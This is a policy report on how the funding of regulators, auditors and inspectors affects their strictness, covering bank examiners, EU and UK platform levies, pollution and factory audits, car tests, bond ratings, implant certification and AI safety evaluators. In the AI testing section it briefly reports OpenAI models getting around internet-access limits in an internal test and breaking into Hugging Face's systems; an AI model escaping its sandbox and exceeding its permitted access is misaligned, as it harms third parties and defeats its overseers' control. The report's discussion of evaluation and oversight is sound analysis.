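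Agarwal and colleagues compared state and federal regulators that examine the same banks. Since the mid-1990s, the two have taken turns examining many state-chartered banks, switching every 12 or 18 months. The rules fix the rotation in advance, so a bank can't choose the more lenient examiner when it gets into trouble. Both examiners rate banks on the same scale of 1 to 5.

From 1996 to 2010, federal examiners made 62% of the downgrades in bank ratings and state examiners made 38%. Among banks that the Federal Reserve supervised jointly with the states, the Fed made 73% of the downgrades. State examiners made 55% of the upgrades, partly reversing the federal downgrades. A typical bank's rating worsened after a federal visit and improved after a state one. The gap was widest in ratings of management quality, where examiners have the most room for judgement.

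When it was the federal examiners' turn, the banks' own accounts also showed more capital, more bad loans and lower profits. Some of these changes began up to six months before the examiners arrived, which suggests that the banks knew what to expect.

The later history of the banks suggests that federal examiners were not simply too harsh. A bank was more likely to end up with a rating of 4 or 5 if federal examiners had been much tougher on it than state examiners. Each increase of one standard deviation in that gap went with a 40% higher chance of such a rating. The researchers also found no sign that banks made fewer new loans during federal turns. They do not treat the link with later trouble as proof that leniency caused it.

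State banking departments depend on fees from the banks they supervise, while the Fed and the FDIC don't charge those banks for routine examinations. An early version of a study that Amit Seru co-wrote raised the possibility that the fees made state regulators lenient, but Seru conceded that he had no conclusive evidence for this, according to *Are State Regulators Too Lax?* (2012).

The 2013 version found better support for two other explanations. State examiners were more lenient when local unemployment was high, probably because they worried that a crackdown would hurt the local economy. They were also more lenient where their departments lacked money and skilled staff. It found no support for the idea that examiners were lenient because they hoped for jobs at the banks. If a shortage of money is part of the problem, replacing fees with a smaller appropriation would make it worse.

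State officials disputed the study. Bill Haraf, California's banking commissioner, pointed out that two of the four authors worked for the Federal Reserve and that a bank's condition can change between examinations. Seru replied that over 15 years such changes should go in both directions. Esther George, who ran the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City, objected that state and federal examiners talk to each other regularly, so their turns examining a bank are less separate than they look. Her point is fair, but such contact should make their ratings more alike, so it doesn't easily explain the gap.

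### How the audit regulator gets its money

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects the accounting firms that audit companies listed on American stock markets. Congress created it in 2002, after the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. Under the unusual funding arrangement Congress chose, most of its money comes from the audited companies rather than the auditors it inspects.

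The charge is called the accounting support fee. Each year the board proposes a budget, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock markets, must approve the budget and the fee. The board then divides most of the total among listed companies in proportion to their average market value, excluding the smallest companies. Brokers and dealers pay the rest.

Suppose listed companies are worth $60 trillion in total and must pay $300 million in fees between them. A company worth $60 billion makes up 0.1% of that value, so it pays $300,000. It owes the same amount whether the board's inspectors praise its auditor or find serious mistakes. It can't easily refuse to pay, because an auditor generally may not give a clean opinion on the accounts of a company whose fee is overdue.

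An accounting firm that dislikes its inspection can't hire a different inspector, and the fees it pays the board are too small to give it much leverage. The board can't use fines to enlarge its budget either, since the money goes to scholarships for accounting students. Some researchers have suggested a similar fund for testing AI.

Thousands of companies share the cost of the PCAOB, so it is less exposed than the OTS was to the loss of a single payer. But the SEC must approve its budget, and Congress can change the law. In 2025 the House of Representatives voted to abolish the board and move its work to the SEC, though the Senate dropped the proposal.

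## How do Europe and Britain charge online platforms for their supervision?

The European Union and Britain both charge large online platforms a levy to pay for supervising them. There is no application fee because a social network doesn't need a regulator's approval before it opens. The EU bases its levy mainly on the number of users, with a limit that depends on profit, while Britain bases its levy on revenue.

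### Who pays the EU fee

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) of 2022 requires the largest platforms and search engines to assess and reduce risks such as the spread of illegal content and harm to children. The European Commission supervises these services itself and leaves smaller ones to national authorities. It designates a service as "very large" if at least 10% of the EU's population, or about 45 million people, use it each month.

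The European Commission charges a yearly fee for each designated service. According to its *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026), there were 24 such services in December 2025, and WhatsApp joined them in January. Peers (2026) notes in *Digital Services Act* that ChatGPT, Roblox and Reddit followed in August.

Towards the end of each year, the European Commission collects fees from online platforms to cover what it expects their supervision to cost the following year. In 2025 it collected €54,819,372 for 2026.

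These forecasts can be quite inaccurate. The Commission expected to spend €58.2 million in 2025 but spent only €42.6 million, partly because it hired 80 new people later in the year than planned. About half of the spending went on staff, and much of the rest on computer systems and outside expertise, including €5 million to the EU's intellectual property office. The Commission will take the €15.7 million surplus into account when it estimates its costs for 2027. Platforms that overpaid in late 2024 will therefore wait two years for the benefit and share it with services that joined the list in the meantime.

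Taxpayers still pay for DSA work that the fee isn't allowed to cover, such as monitoring national laws. This work cost €3.6 million in 2025.

### How a company with no profit can pay nothing

The Commission divides the bill by setting a basic amount for each service, based on how many days of the year the service was designated. It then adjusts this amount in proportion to the service's average monthly users in the EU, according to its fee regulation on EUR-Lex. A company's total fee for all its services can't exceed 0.05% of its worldwide net income (revenue minus costs) in the preceding financial year.

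Suppose the Commission needs €15 million from three companies, each with one service designated all year.

| Company | EU users | Worldwide profit | Maximum fee | Share by users | Final fee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 200 million | None | €0 | €6 million | €0 |
| B | 200 million | €30 billion | €15 million | €6 million | €11 million |
| C | 100 million | €8 billion | €4 million | €3 million | €4 million |

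Company A has 40% of the users, so its share would be €6 million. But A made no profit, so its cap of 0.05% of profit is zero and it pays no fee. Because the fees are supposed to cover the Commission's estimated costs, B and C have to make up the difference. Splitting A's €6 million by users would raise B's bill to €10 million and C's to €5 million. C's maximum is €4 million, so B has to pay the remaining €1 million as well. B ends up paying €11 million, nearly twice its original share, although it has no more users than A.

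A's revenue does not affect this result. The company could take in €100 billion a year and still pay nothing if its costs were just as high. OpenAI, which owns ChatGPT, would also owe nothing after a loss-making year.

If B's profit were only €20 billion, its maximum would be €10 million, and the Commission would be €1 million short with no other company left to charge. Such a shortfall isn't an immediate danger in practice. To raise the €54.8 million it collected in 2025, the Commission needed companies with combined profits of at least €110 billion, and the biggest technology companies together earn far more than that.

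Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, said its fee for 2024 was €11 million, according to Brussels Signal's *Meta and TikTok defeat European Commission in court on DSA fees* (2025). Only a company with a profit of at least €22 billion could owe that much. Catenaa's *Meta, TikTok win EU court fight over tech fees* (2025) reports that Meta and TikTok objected to a system that burdened profitable companies and exempted loss-making ones with many users. They won in court, but on a different point.

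### Why the court annulled Meta's and TikTok's fees

The DSA requires the Commission to set fees in two steps. The Commission first sets out the general method in a "delegated act", which the European Parliament or the member states can block. It then fixes each company's fee in a yearly "implementing act". The General Court's *TikTok Technology v Commission* (2025) describes how the two acts relate.

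The Commission adopted its general method in March 2023 but left out how to count users. In November 2023, it attached a common counting method to each company's fee decision. The counting method used data from outside companies, according to SCL's *General Court annuls European Commission's decisions setting supervisory fees*.

On 10 September 2025 the General Court, the lower of the EU's two main courts, annulled the 2023 decisions for Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. It reasoned that nobody can calculate the fee without counting users, so the counting method belonged in the delegated act. Eucrim, a journal of EU criminal law, explains that when the Commission put the method in the individual decisions instead, it bypassed the procedure that lets legislators object.

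The choice of counting method can move millions of euros from one company's bill to another's. If the Commission could choose the method when it calculates the bills, it would have more freedom to favour or punish particular companies.

The companies didn't get their money back. The judges found no error in requiring them to pay for 2023, and they kept the annulled decisions in force for up to 12 months after the judgments become final so that the Commission could correct the method. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, the Commission can do this by adopting a new delegated act or amending the old one.

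By March 2026 both cases were on appeal at the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, so the judgments were not yet final and the 12 months had not begun. The Commission has kept charging the fee, and every company paid its 2025 fee on time.

More companies have gone to court since. The European Commission listed three pending challenges to the 2024 fees, from Meta, TikTok and Google. It listed six to the 2025 fees, from the same three companies plus Amazon, the clothing retailer Zalando and the pornography site Stripchat. A platform that wants European users can't switch regulators the way Countrywide did, but it can make the fee expensive for the Commission to defend.

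### Britain charges by revenue

Britain's Online Safety Act of 2023 gives similar work to Ofcom, the communications regulator. Ofcom must recover its costs for this work from the companies it regulates, and it carries any surplus or shortfall into the next year.

A company owes the fee if its "qualifying worldwide revenue" is at least £250 million. This is what it earns worldwide from the parts of its services that the Act covers, such as those that show search results, pornography or other users' posts. A company is exempt if less than £10 million of that revenue comes from users in Britain.

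According to Ofcom's *Online safety fees* (2025), the regulator divides its costs by the combined qualifying revenue of all fee-paying companies, and charges each company that percentage of its own qualifying revenue. For example, if Ofcom had to recover £70 million from companies with £280 billion of qualifying revenue, the rate would be 0.025%. A company with £2 billion of qualifying revenue would owe £500,000, whether or not it made a profit.

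That rate is in the middle of the 0.02% to 0.03% range that Ofcom expected, as Digital Watch's *Ofcom closes initial online safety fees notification window* reported in April 2026. More than 40 providers submitted returns for the first year, which runs from April 2026 to March 2027. Ofcom has since set the final rate and sent the first invoices, based on 2024 revenue, in October 2026.

Meta, Google, Microsoft and X all raised concerns about the proposed fees, according to MLex's *Meta, Google and others push back on proposed UK online safety fees*. The law firm Pinsent Masons (2025) reported that some companies had asked Ofcom to cap the fees or base them on profit. Ofcom decided to base the fees on revenue alone, as CMS's *Online Safety Act* explains.

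The government decides who pays, because the technology secretary sets the revenue threshold and must approve exemptions. As technology secretary, Kendall (2025) agreed to the £10 million exemption in a letter, *Implementation of the Online Safety Act*, because it would encourage foreign companies to enter the British market. She planned to review the threshold after the first year, and urged Ofcom to consider exempting lower-risk sectors such as vertical search engines, which search for one kind of thing, like flights.

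The £10 million exemption helps companies just starting in Britain, but it creates a steep jump in the fee. A foreign platform with £8 billion of qualifying worldwide revenue owes nothing if £9.9 million of it comes from British users. At £10 million, it owes 0.025% of the full £8 billion, which is £2 million, or a fifth of its British revenue. Ofcom could remove the jump by phasing the fee in as British revenue grows.

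### Profit, revenue or users?

In a hypothetical example, three platforms have to share a £10 million bill. One is a very profitable video site, one is an online shop that sells a lot at a low margin, and one is a popular start-up that loses money.

| | Video site | Online shop | Start-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 100 million | 50 million | 50 million |
| Revenue | £4 billion | £5 billion | £1 billion |
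| Profit | £1 billion | £250 million | None |
| **Fee, divided by users** | £5 million | £2.5 million | £2.5 million |
| **Fee, divided by revenue** | £4 million | £5 million | £1 million |
| **Fee, divided by profit** | £8 million | £2 million | £0 |

Which of these divisions is fairest depends on what the fee is for. If companies should pay according to how many people they could harm, user numbers make the most sense, though they would be hard on a charity with a popular free website. Profit is the best guide to what a company can comfortably afford. But a company may make a loss because it is spending heavily to grow, and the start-up needs as much supervision as the shop if its service is equally risky. Charging by revenue is a compromise that makes the start-up pay something, but it is hard on the shop, because most of the shop's revenue goes straight to its suppliers.

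None of the three measures how much work a company causes. The Commission had opened 19 formal proceedings against platforms by the end of 2025, but companies don't pay a higher fee for being under investigation. Careful companies may therefore subsidise careless ones. Kendall seems to have had this in mind when she welcomed a review to ensure that the British fee didn't overburden "safe and responsible businesses". An hourly charge, like the one that American nuclear companies pay, would fix this, but it would also give platforms a reason to complain about every extra question. Under a levy, opening or closing an investigation doesn't change the Commission's income.

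Revenue and profit are easier to measure than users, since large companies already have their accounts audited. Counting users requires deciding how to treat people who visit without logging in, people with two devices, and automated accounts. The companies have the best data on their users, but they also have a reason to undercount them.

Revenue is harder to measure when the law covers only part of a business. Suppose a company earns £400 million from a subscription that includes a discussion forum, which the British law covers, and file storage, which it doesn't. Customers spend 70% of their time on the forum, but it accounts for half of the running costs. The company could attribute £280 million to the forum based on time and owe the fee, or £200 million based on costs and owe nothing. Ofcom requires a "just and reasonable" split, and it had to ask some companies for more information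 after their first returns. Splitting profit would be even harder, because the company would also have to divide its costs. The EU avoids the problem by basing its limit on the whole company's profit.

At today's rates, companies have little reason to rearrange their accounts to avoid either fee. Reporting €1 billion less profit would lower a company's maximum EU fee by only €500,000. Excluding £1 billion of revenue from the British calculation would save £250,000 at a rate of 0.025%. If the rates were a hundred times higher, companies would have much more reason to try, and profit would probably be easier to reduce than revenue, because a company has some choice over when it records its costs.

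Revenue and user numbers affect more than the fee. British fines depend on the same revenue figure, so a company that reports less revenue also lowers the largest fine it could face. In the EU, a company that shows it has fewer users may escape designation, and with it the strictest rules. Amazon, Zalando and several pornography sites have challenged their designations in court. Profit has no such side effects, but revenue is probably the best of the three bases for a levy that has to reach large companies whether or not they make money.

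The EU could close its biggest gap by basing the fee limit on revenue instead of profit, while still counting users. With a limit of 0.01% of revenue, a company that took in €100 billion and made no profit could owe up to €10 million.

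## What happens when a firm chooses and pays its own inspector?

Many laws require a check but let the firm hire the checker. Listed companies choose the accountants who audit their books, and makers of medical devices in Europe choose the private company that certifies their products. AI companies that bring in outside evaluators usually choose them too. A social network, by contrast, can't choose which regulator supervises it in Europe.

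Under this auditee-pays model, the inspector's next contract depends on the firm being inspected, which wants a good result. Even without bribes, inspectors who find fewer faults keep more clients, so lenient inspection companies tend to grow, while strict ones lose business or become more lenient.

### How a firm can shop for a verdict

Letting a firm choose its inspector can make unsafe equipment more likely to pass, even if every inspector is honest. For example, a Ferris wheel might have a hairline crack that each of three inspectors has a 20% chance of missing. If the state sends one of them, the wheel has a 20% chance of passing. If the owner can quietly consult all three and submit the report he likes best, the wheel passes unless all three notice the crack. Assuming their mistakes are unrelated, the chance of passing rises to 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%.

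Requiring the owner to submit every report would fix this version of the problem, but he could still hire an inspector known to be lenient.

### When reputation and liability keep inspectors honest

Anna, the fairground inspector, lost $20,000 in expected income by failing a wheel whose owner had hired her. The threat of a lawsuit could outweigh that loss. Suppose a cracked wheel that she passes has a 1% chance of hurting someone, and a court would certainly blame her. She then has a financial reason to fail it only if the lawsuit would take more than $2 million from her. If she owns just $500,000, she can't lose more than that, so her expected loss is $5,000 and she is still $15,000 better off passing the wheel.

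Liability works better against a large inspection company with plenty of assets, and for accidents that happen soon and have an obvious cause. It works badly for pollution, because nobody can trace one child's asthma to one false reading.

*An Empirical Analysis of Changes in the Relative Timeliness* summarises the usual defence of credit-rating agencies, which is that their business depends so heavily on their reputation with investors that no single fee is worth risking it. The paper also cites studies that found higher ratings where issuers pay for them.

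Reputation works only if the people who rely on a verdict notice mistakes and can reject that inspector's future reports. Bond investors can do this to some extent. But a driver with a smoky old car just wants it to pass its emissions test, so a garage can build an excellent reputation with its customers by being lenient. The neighbours who breathe the exhaust have no say in which garage he uses.

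### The pollution audits in Gujarat

The strongest evidence about changing this model comes from Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Since 1996, many of its most polluting plants have had to submit a yearly report from an outside auditor, who visits three times a year to measure pollution. The plants originally hired and paid the auditors themselves. Among other safeguards, an audit firm could work for the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could ban auditors who filed false reports.

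*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that these safeguards weren't working. Plants that reported paying for an audit paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $500). A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the study, cost about 40,000 rupees. At those prices, some auditors were probably making up readings.

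The researchers and the state regulator tried a different system on plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. Of the 473 plants in the study, 233 were randomly assigned to the new system and 240 stayed under the old one.

Under the new system, the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept the choice. The auditor received a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool of money the researchers had raised, so the plant paid nothing. Staff from independent engineering colleges then made unannounced visits, usually within a couple of weeks, to repeat a random 20% of the measurements. These repeats are called back-checks.

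In the second year, the researchers also began paying auditors for accuracy, which they judged by comparing the auditors' readings with the back-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

Late that year, the colleges made the same surprise visits to some plants under the old system. The table shows the share of airborne particle readings that fell just inside the legal limit, between 75% and 100% of it.

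| | According to auditors | According to back-checks |
|---|---|---|
| Plants that hired their own auditor | 73% | 19% |
| Plants with an assigned auditor | 39% | 14% |

Under the old system, auditors reported 93% of the particle readings as within the limit, but back-checks found that only 41% were. Auditors seem to have favoured numbers just under the limit because such numbers made a plant look compliant without making it look suspiciously clean.

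Across all pollutants, about 29 in every 100 readings under the old system falsely showed a plant to be within the limit. The new system cut this to roughly 5 in 100. It didn't end false reporting, since assigned auditors still reported far more particle readings just under the limit than the back-checks found.

In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once. Duflo and colleagues found that the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit when the researchers had assigned it to the plant than when the plant had hired it. The improvement therefore didn't come from finding more honest auditors.

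### Did the plants pollute less?

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at plants in both groups. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary) lower under the new system. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, from J-PAL, the research network the four researchers belong to, describes this as a 28% cut in air and water pollution. In the original paper, however, most of the improvement was in water pollution, and the drop in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance.

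The size of the effect also depends on a few extremely dirty plants under the old system. When the researchers limited the influence of the most extreme readings, the estimate fell to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. They argue that the extreme readings were real, because the same plants had a record of violations.

More accurate audits barely changed the share of readings within the legal limit. The dirtiest plants cleaned up the most, probably because the regulator saved its harshest penalties for them. It threatened to close the plant or cut off its power in over 70% of cases where its own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, but in under 10% of cases where the reading was less than one and a half times the limit.

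Duflo and colleagues estimate that the new system costs about $1,300 per plant and brings $7,300 in benefits from cleaner air and water, but they call these figures far from definitive. The experiment lasted only two years, and the back-checkers might eventually collude with the auditors.

### Which change made the auditors more honest?

The experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from changing who paid. The new system also assigned auditors to plants, back-checked their work and later added bonuses for accuracy. It paid auditors nearly twice the usual fee as well. There were too few plants to test each change separately.

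The changes probably depended on each other. If the pool had paid the auditors but the plants had still chosen them, lenient auditors would have kept getting work. Without back-checks, a plant could still have offered its assigned auditor a bribe, or the auditor could have made up the readings without visiting the plant. And if the fee had stayed at 24,000 rupees, even an honest auditor would have struggled to pay for the laboratory tests.

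There is some evidence that the bonuses helped. Auditors' readings at the plants under the new system jumped when the bonuses began at the start of the second year, while readings at the other plants stayed flat. This is weaker evidence than the main result, because something else might have changed that January. Back-checks may have helped too, since auditors at plants under the old system reported more accurately if they had recently had one.

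Gujarat later adopted a version of the system across the state. The regulator approved the change in 2012 and issued the new rules in January 2015, according to 3ie, which helped fund the study. Software now assigns auditors at random, so neither the plant nor an official can pick one. Plants pay for the audits again, but at a fixed price. Gujarat's officials evidently thought that a plant's money would do little harm if the plant couldn't use it to reward a lenient auditor. That seems plausible, but the experiment didn't test it, because plants under the experiment's new system paid nothing.

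### When the supplier pays for a factory audit

Clothing and toy brands often send auditors to check for child labour, unpaid wages and fire hazards at the factories that supply them. The auditors' reports can be badly wrong. In 2012, a fire killed hundreds of workers at a factory in Pakistan a few weeks after auditors had certified its working conditions. Locked exits and barred windows trapped some of the victims.

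The brand, the factory or the factory's agent may pay for an audit. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) examined 16,795 audits that one large auditing company carried out at 5,819 factories in 66 countries between 2004 and 2009. The average audit found 6.5 violations when the brand paid and 5.9 when the factory or agent paid, a difference of about 8%.

This study comes closer than the Gujarat experiment to isolating the effect of payment. The same company did every audit, and the brands nearly always decided which factories to audit and who would pay, so a factory that paid usually couldn't shop for a lenient auditor. Short and colleagues also compared audits of the same factory, which rules out the possibility that factories that paid were already better run.

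However, the brands didn't decide at random who would pay. The auditing company's managers told the researchers that the decision had nothing to do with a factory's record, but a brand might have asked a factory to pay once the factory seemed to be improving. Nobody repeated the audits, so it's impossible to know how many violations the auditors missed.

If the 8% estimate is right, who pays matters about as much as several more ordinary details about the auditors. Teams found 4% fewer violations when a member had visited the factory before, and all-male teams found about 5% fewer than all-female teams. Teams found another 0.14 violations for each extra training course their best-trained member had taken, so about four courses would make up for the factory paying. A brand that can't afford every audit could still get better reports by sending well-trained auditors who are new to the factory.

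### Car tests at a fixed price

Car owners in New York State choose a private garage to test their car's emissions, and the state fixes the price. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analysed 28 million of these tests from 2007 to 2010, when a test cost about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere. Garages couldn't compete on price, but they could attract drivers by making the test easier to pass.

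A garage stands to gain more from servicing and repairs than from the test fee. Servicing and repairing a 2006 Jeep Grand Cherokee cost over $2,200 a year, and drivers whose cars had failed were 11% less likely to return to the same garage the next year. But a garage could lose its licence for cheating. In 2010 the state revoked 66 licences and suspended 109, out of more than 11,000 garages.

Garages with more rivals nearby passed a slightly higher share of cars, after accounting for each car's age, model and mileage. Each additional rival within a fifth of a mile was associated with about nine more passes per 10,000 tests, compared with about 700 failures per 10,000.

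Two patterns in the data suggest that the extra passes came from cheating. A mechanic can hide a fault by wiping the car's computer, but the car must then be driven for a while before it finishes its self-checks. The state let cars from 2000 or earlier take the test with two of these checks unfinished, and newer cars with only one. That made the older cars easier to pass dishonestly, and rivals raised pass rates only for those cars. Rivals also had no such effect on garages that tested only their own organisation's vehicles, such as a city's police cars, and so had no customers to lose.

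Newer research from Chile found a much larger effect. The Chilean government decides how many companies may test cars in each area, and about half of the areas have only one. *Competition and Misconduct in Certification Markets* (Barahona, Montero and Skorin, 2026) used over 15 million inspections of cars at least ten years old to study what happened when the government let in another company.

A new rival raised the existing company's pass rate for the full inspection by nearly 10 percentage points. For the emissions part alone, the pass rate rose from 90% to about 95%, which cut the failure rate by about half. Pass rates started to rise about six months before the rival opened. The existing company knew the rival was coming and may have wanted to build a reputation among drivers for passing cars easily.

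Barahona and colleagues think the New York effect was small because most garages there already had many competitors, and one more rival changes little when nearly everyone is lenient. When they applied the New York method to Santiago, where several companies compete, they also found almost no effect. Going from one company to two made the biggest difference.

They also found that local air pollution rose by about 20% after a rival arrived. Some of that rise may have come from growing traffic, because the government mostly added companies where the number of vehicles was increasing. The researchers used the timing of each arrival to separate the two effects, but may not have done so completely. They found no increase in road accidents, perhaps because drivers fix bad brakes for their own safety once they know about them.

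Drivers in Chile pay for the test whether the area has one testing company or several. A company funded entirely by drivers was fairly strict when drivers couldn't go elsewhere. This suggests that letting the customer choose the inspector does more damage than letting the customer pay, at least when the customer is one driver among thousands. A sole inspector with a single very large client might still be afraid to upset it.

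Barahona and colleagues recommend having companies bid for the sole contract to inspect cars in each area, as already happens in parts of Europe. Another option is to keep several companies but assign each driver to one of them, with a charge for switching. The main drawback for drivers might be slower service. Inspections became 26% quicker after a rival company arrived, though this may be partly because inspectors checked the cars less carefully.

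### Bond ratings before and after 1974

A company that borrows by selling bonds usually pays an agency to rate how likely it is to repay them. A better rating lets it borrow more cheaply. Until the 1970s, the big American agencies made their money by selling ratings to investors deciding which bonds to buy. Moody's began charging the companies that issued the bonds in 1970, and Standard & Poor's (S&P) followed in July 1974.

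For four years, Moody's charged bond issuers for its ratings while S&P charged investors. Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012), in *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?*, compared the two agencies' ratings of the same corporate bonds, issued from 1971 to 1978. While only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher than S&P's. After S&P also began charging issuers, its ratings rose until the two no longer differed.

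The average rise was about a fifth of a rating category. Jiang and colleagues estimate that this lowered a bond's interest rate by about 0.1 percentage points and saved the issuer $51,000 a year in 1974 dollars. A change in the economy can't easily explain the rise, because it should also have affected Moody's ratings of the same bonds.

Higher ratings can still be accurate. S&P may have been too strict before 1974, or issuers may have shared more information once they were paying. But its ratings rose only for bonds that probably brought in larger fees or whose issuers had weaker credit and so more to gain from a generous rating. More information should have changed the ratings of other bonds too. The researchers' explanation, that issuers gained bargaining power, fits this pattern better, although the evidence comes from one agency that changed its business model once.

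Adding competitors doesn't seem to have made rating agencies stricter. According to Bennett and colleagues, an earlier study found that bond ratings rose after a third agency entered the market, much as pass rates rose in Chile.

The Progressive Policy Institute, a think tank in Washington, argues that charging issuers for ratings gives investors a stronger and less biased signal than the alternatives. It notes that even during the 2008 financial crisis, mortgage securities with higher ratings defaulted less often. That is a good reason to think the ratings contained real information, but it doesn't rule out inflated ratings. If an agency had rated every security two steps too high, the better ones would still have defaulted less often.

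### Other payers have interests too

Going back to charging investors might only replace one bias with another. An investor who already owns a company's bonds wants a high rating, because a downgrade would lower their value, while an investor about to buy them would prefer a low one. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) describes research in which the client's position influenced the ratings participants gave. The bias was weaker when the rated company had sophisticated investors who might scrutinise the rating. The researchers call their evidence preliminary.

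Brands that pay for factory audits may also prefer not to know about some problems, especially if fixing them would delay an order. Insurers have a better reason to want accurate reports, since they lose money if they underestimate a risk. But an insurer cares mainly about the harm it would have to pay for, which may exclude much of the harm to the public.

There is little evidence about how well these alternatives work. For that reason, *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) does not recommend a way of paying AI auditors.

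### The PIP breast implants

A private certifier has to approve a breast implant before a company can sell it in the European Union. National governments authorise these certifiers, which EU law calls notified bodies. The manufacturer chooses and pays its certifier, which can be from any member country.

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, chose TÜV Rheinland, a large German certifier, in 1997. PIP then filled many of its implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical silicone in its approved design. About 300,000 women worldwide received PIP implants, which were unusually likely to rupture.

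TÜV Rheinland visited PIP's factory eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit in advance. PIP's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, later admitted to police that he had told staff to hide the truth from the inspectors. TÜV Rheinland never tested the implants or examined PIP's purchase records. The records might have exposed the fraud, because PIP was buying far too little medical silicone for the number of implants it sold. The French regulator discovered the industrial silicone when it inspected the factory in March 2010, after surgeons had reported an unusual number of ruptures. A French court convicted Mas of fraud in 2013.

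It isn't clear that payment was to blame. TÜV Rheinland described itself as a victim of the fraud, and in 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that certifiers had no general duty under the law at the time to make surprise visits, test products or examine business records, and had to act only if they had evidence that something might be wrong. A government inspector who followed the same rules could have missed the industrial silicone too. But TÜV Rheinland was free to do more than the minimum, and a certifier that does so risks losing the client to a competitor. In 2021 a Paris appeal court found TÜV Rheinland negligent.

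A 2012 undercover investigation by the *BMJ* and the *Daily Telegraph* gave more direct evidence that manufacturers could shop for a lenient certifier. Reporters posed as the makers of an invented hip implant, with a design much like one already withdrawn for harming patients, and found a certifier prepared to approve it.

The EU has since changed the rules, but manufacturers still pay their certifiers. Since 2021, certifiers have had to make a surprise visit to each maker of higher-risk devices at least once every five years. The same lead auditor should not normally inspect a manufacturer for more than three years in a row, which makes sense given that returning auditors found fewer problems in the factory study. A manufacturer can't apply to two certifiers at once for the same device, and it has to tell a new certifier if another one has turned the device down. These rules make it harder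 to hide fraud or a rejection, but a manufacturer can still choose a certifier with a reputation for leniency. Random assignment, as in Gujarat, would prevent that.

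## Who pays for AI safety testing now?

AI developers run and pay for most of the safety tests on their own models. Taxpayers, philanthropists or the developers themselves pay for tests run by outsiders. A European maker of breast implants can't sell them without a certifier's approval, but AI developers have mostly given outside evaluators access voluntarily. Control over access gives developers power even over evaluators they don't pay.

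Until recently, an outside evaluator usually tested a nearly finished model over the internet, much as a customer would use it. The evaluator might ask it for help with a cyberattack or give it a task that encouraged cheating. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) points out that such tests reveal little about risks inside the company, where employees use powerful models long before the public does. In 2026, OpenAI models got around limits on their internet access during an internal test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the final version shortly before release could not have caught this. Apollo hopes to do embedded evaluations itself, but its point about timing is correct.

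Anthropic and OpenAI have since let in embedded assessors, who are outside evaluators with employee-like access to an AI company. They can work in its offices, question its staff and test the systems meant to keep its models under control.

### Taxpayers

Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation test models at public expense. The British institute had a budget of about £66 million a year in 2025. The American centre, part of the Commerce Department, has had far less. In 2024 Congress set aside up to $10 million for its predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute.

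A government tester can report bad results without costing her employer a fee, but public funding doesn't give her the right to examine a model. The Commerce Department had to sign agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before testing their models, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

Taxpayers also support at least one private evaluator. The British institute has given money to METR, an American non-profit that studies whether developers could lose control of their AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own). The European Union's AI Office pays METR for technical advice on the same risk.

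### Philanthropists

METR gets most of its income from donations. In August 2026 it announced that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. That is nearly a year's budget for the British institute, although donors may spread their payments over several years.

METR hasn't accepted funding from AI companies. Its *Why donate?* says it also can't take donations made or directed by employees of frontier AI companies. METR's founder, Elizabeth Barnes, once wrote that it was open to gifts from individual employees if they weren't senior decision-makers and such gifts made up less than half of its funding. The current, stricter rule matters because many of these employees own shares in their company. An engineer with $20 million in shares could donate generously, but could also lose a lot of money if METR published a damaging report.

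METR does accept "significant free tokens" from AI companies. Tokens are the chunks of text that models read and write, and developers normally charge for each one. METR uses the free tokens for research and engineering as well as evaluations, and would otherwise have to raise money for them. It would presumably have to refuse cash from a developer to buy the same tokens. METR discloses the gift, but it still benefits from the companies it assesses.

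Donors can also have ties to AI companies. METR has received grants recommended by the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main funder, Jaan Tallinn, led an early investment round in Anthropic. That doesn't show that Tallinn has influenced METR's work. But much of the money for AI safety comes from people who made their fortunes in technology, so a ban on donations from companies can't remove every such tie.

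An evaluator can also depend heavily on one donor. Epoch AI, a non-profit that tracks what AI models can do, received $22.7 million from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving in October 2026 and $8.5 million in April 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Funders*. Losing such a donor would hurt Epoch, but the donor isn't a company whose models Epoch measures.

In *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, Koivula and Tlaie (2025) called philanthropic support unpredictable and insufficient. METR's fundraising since then suggests that a well-known evaluator can raise a lot of money, but that success doesn't help a new evaluator that donors haven't heard of. Foundations can also decline to renew grants if their priorities change.

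The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, set up the AI Safety Fund in 2023 with more than $10 million from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several philanthropic donors. The independent Meridian Institute managed the fund at first. The fund makes grants for safety research, so a donor company can't use it to hire a friendly auditor for its own model. But company contributions are voluntary, and the original sum would pay for only about six weeks of the British institute's work.

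### Developers

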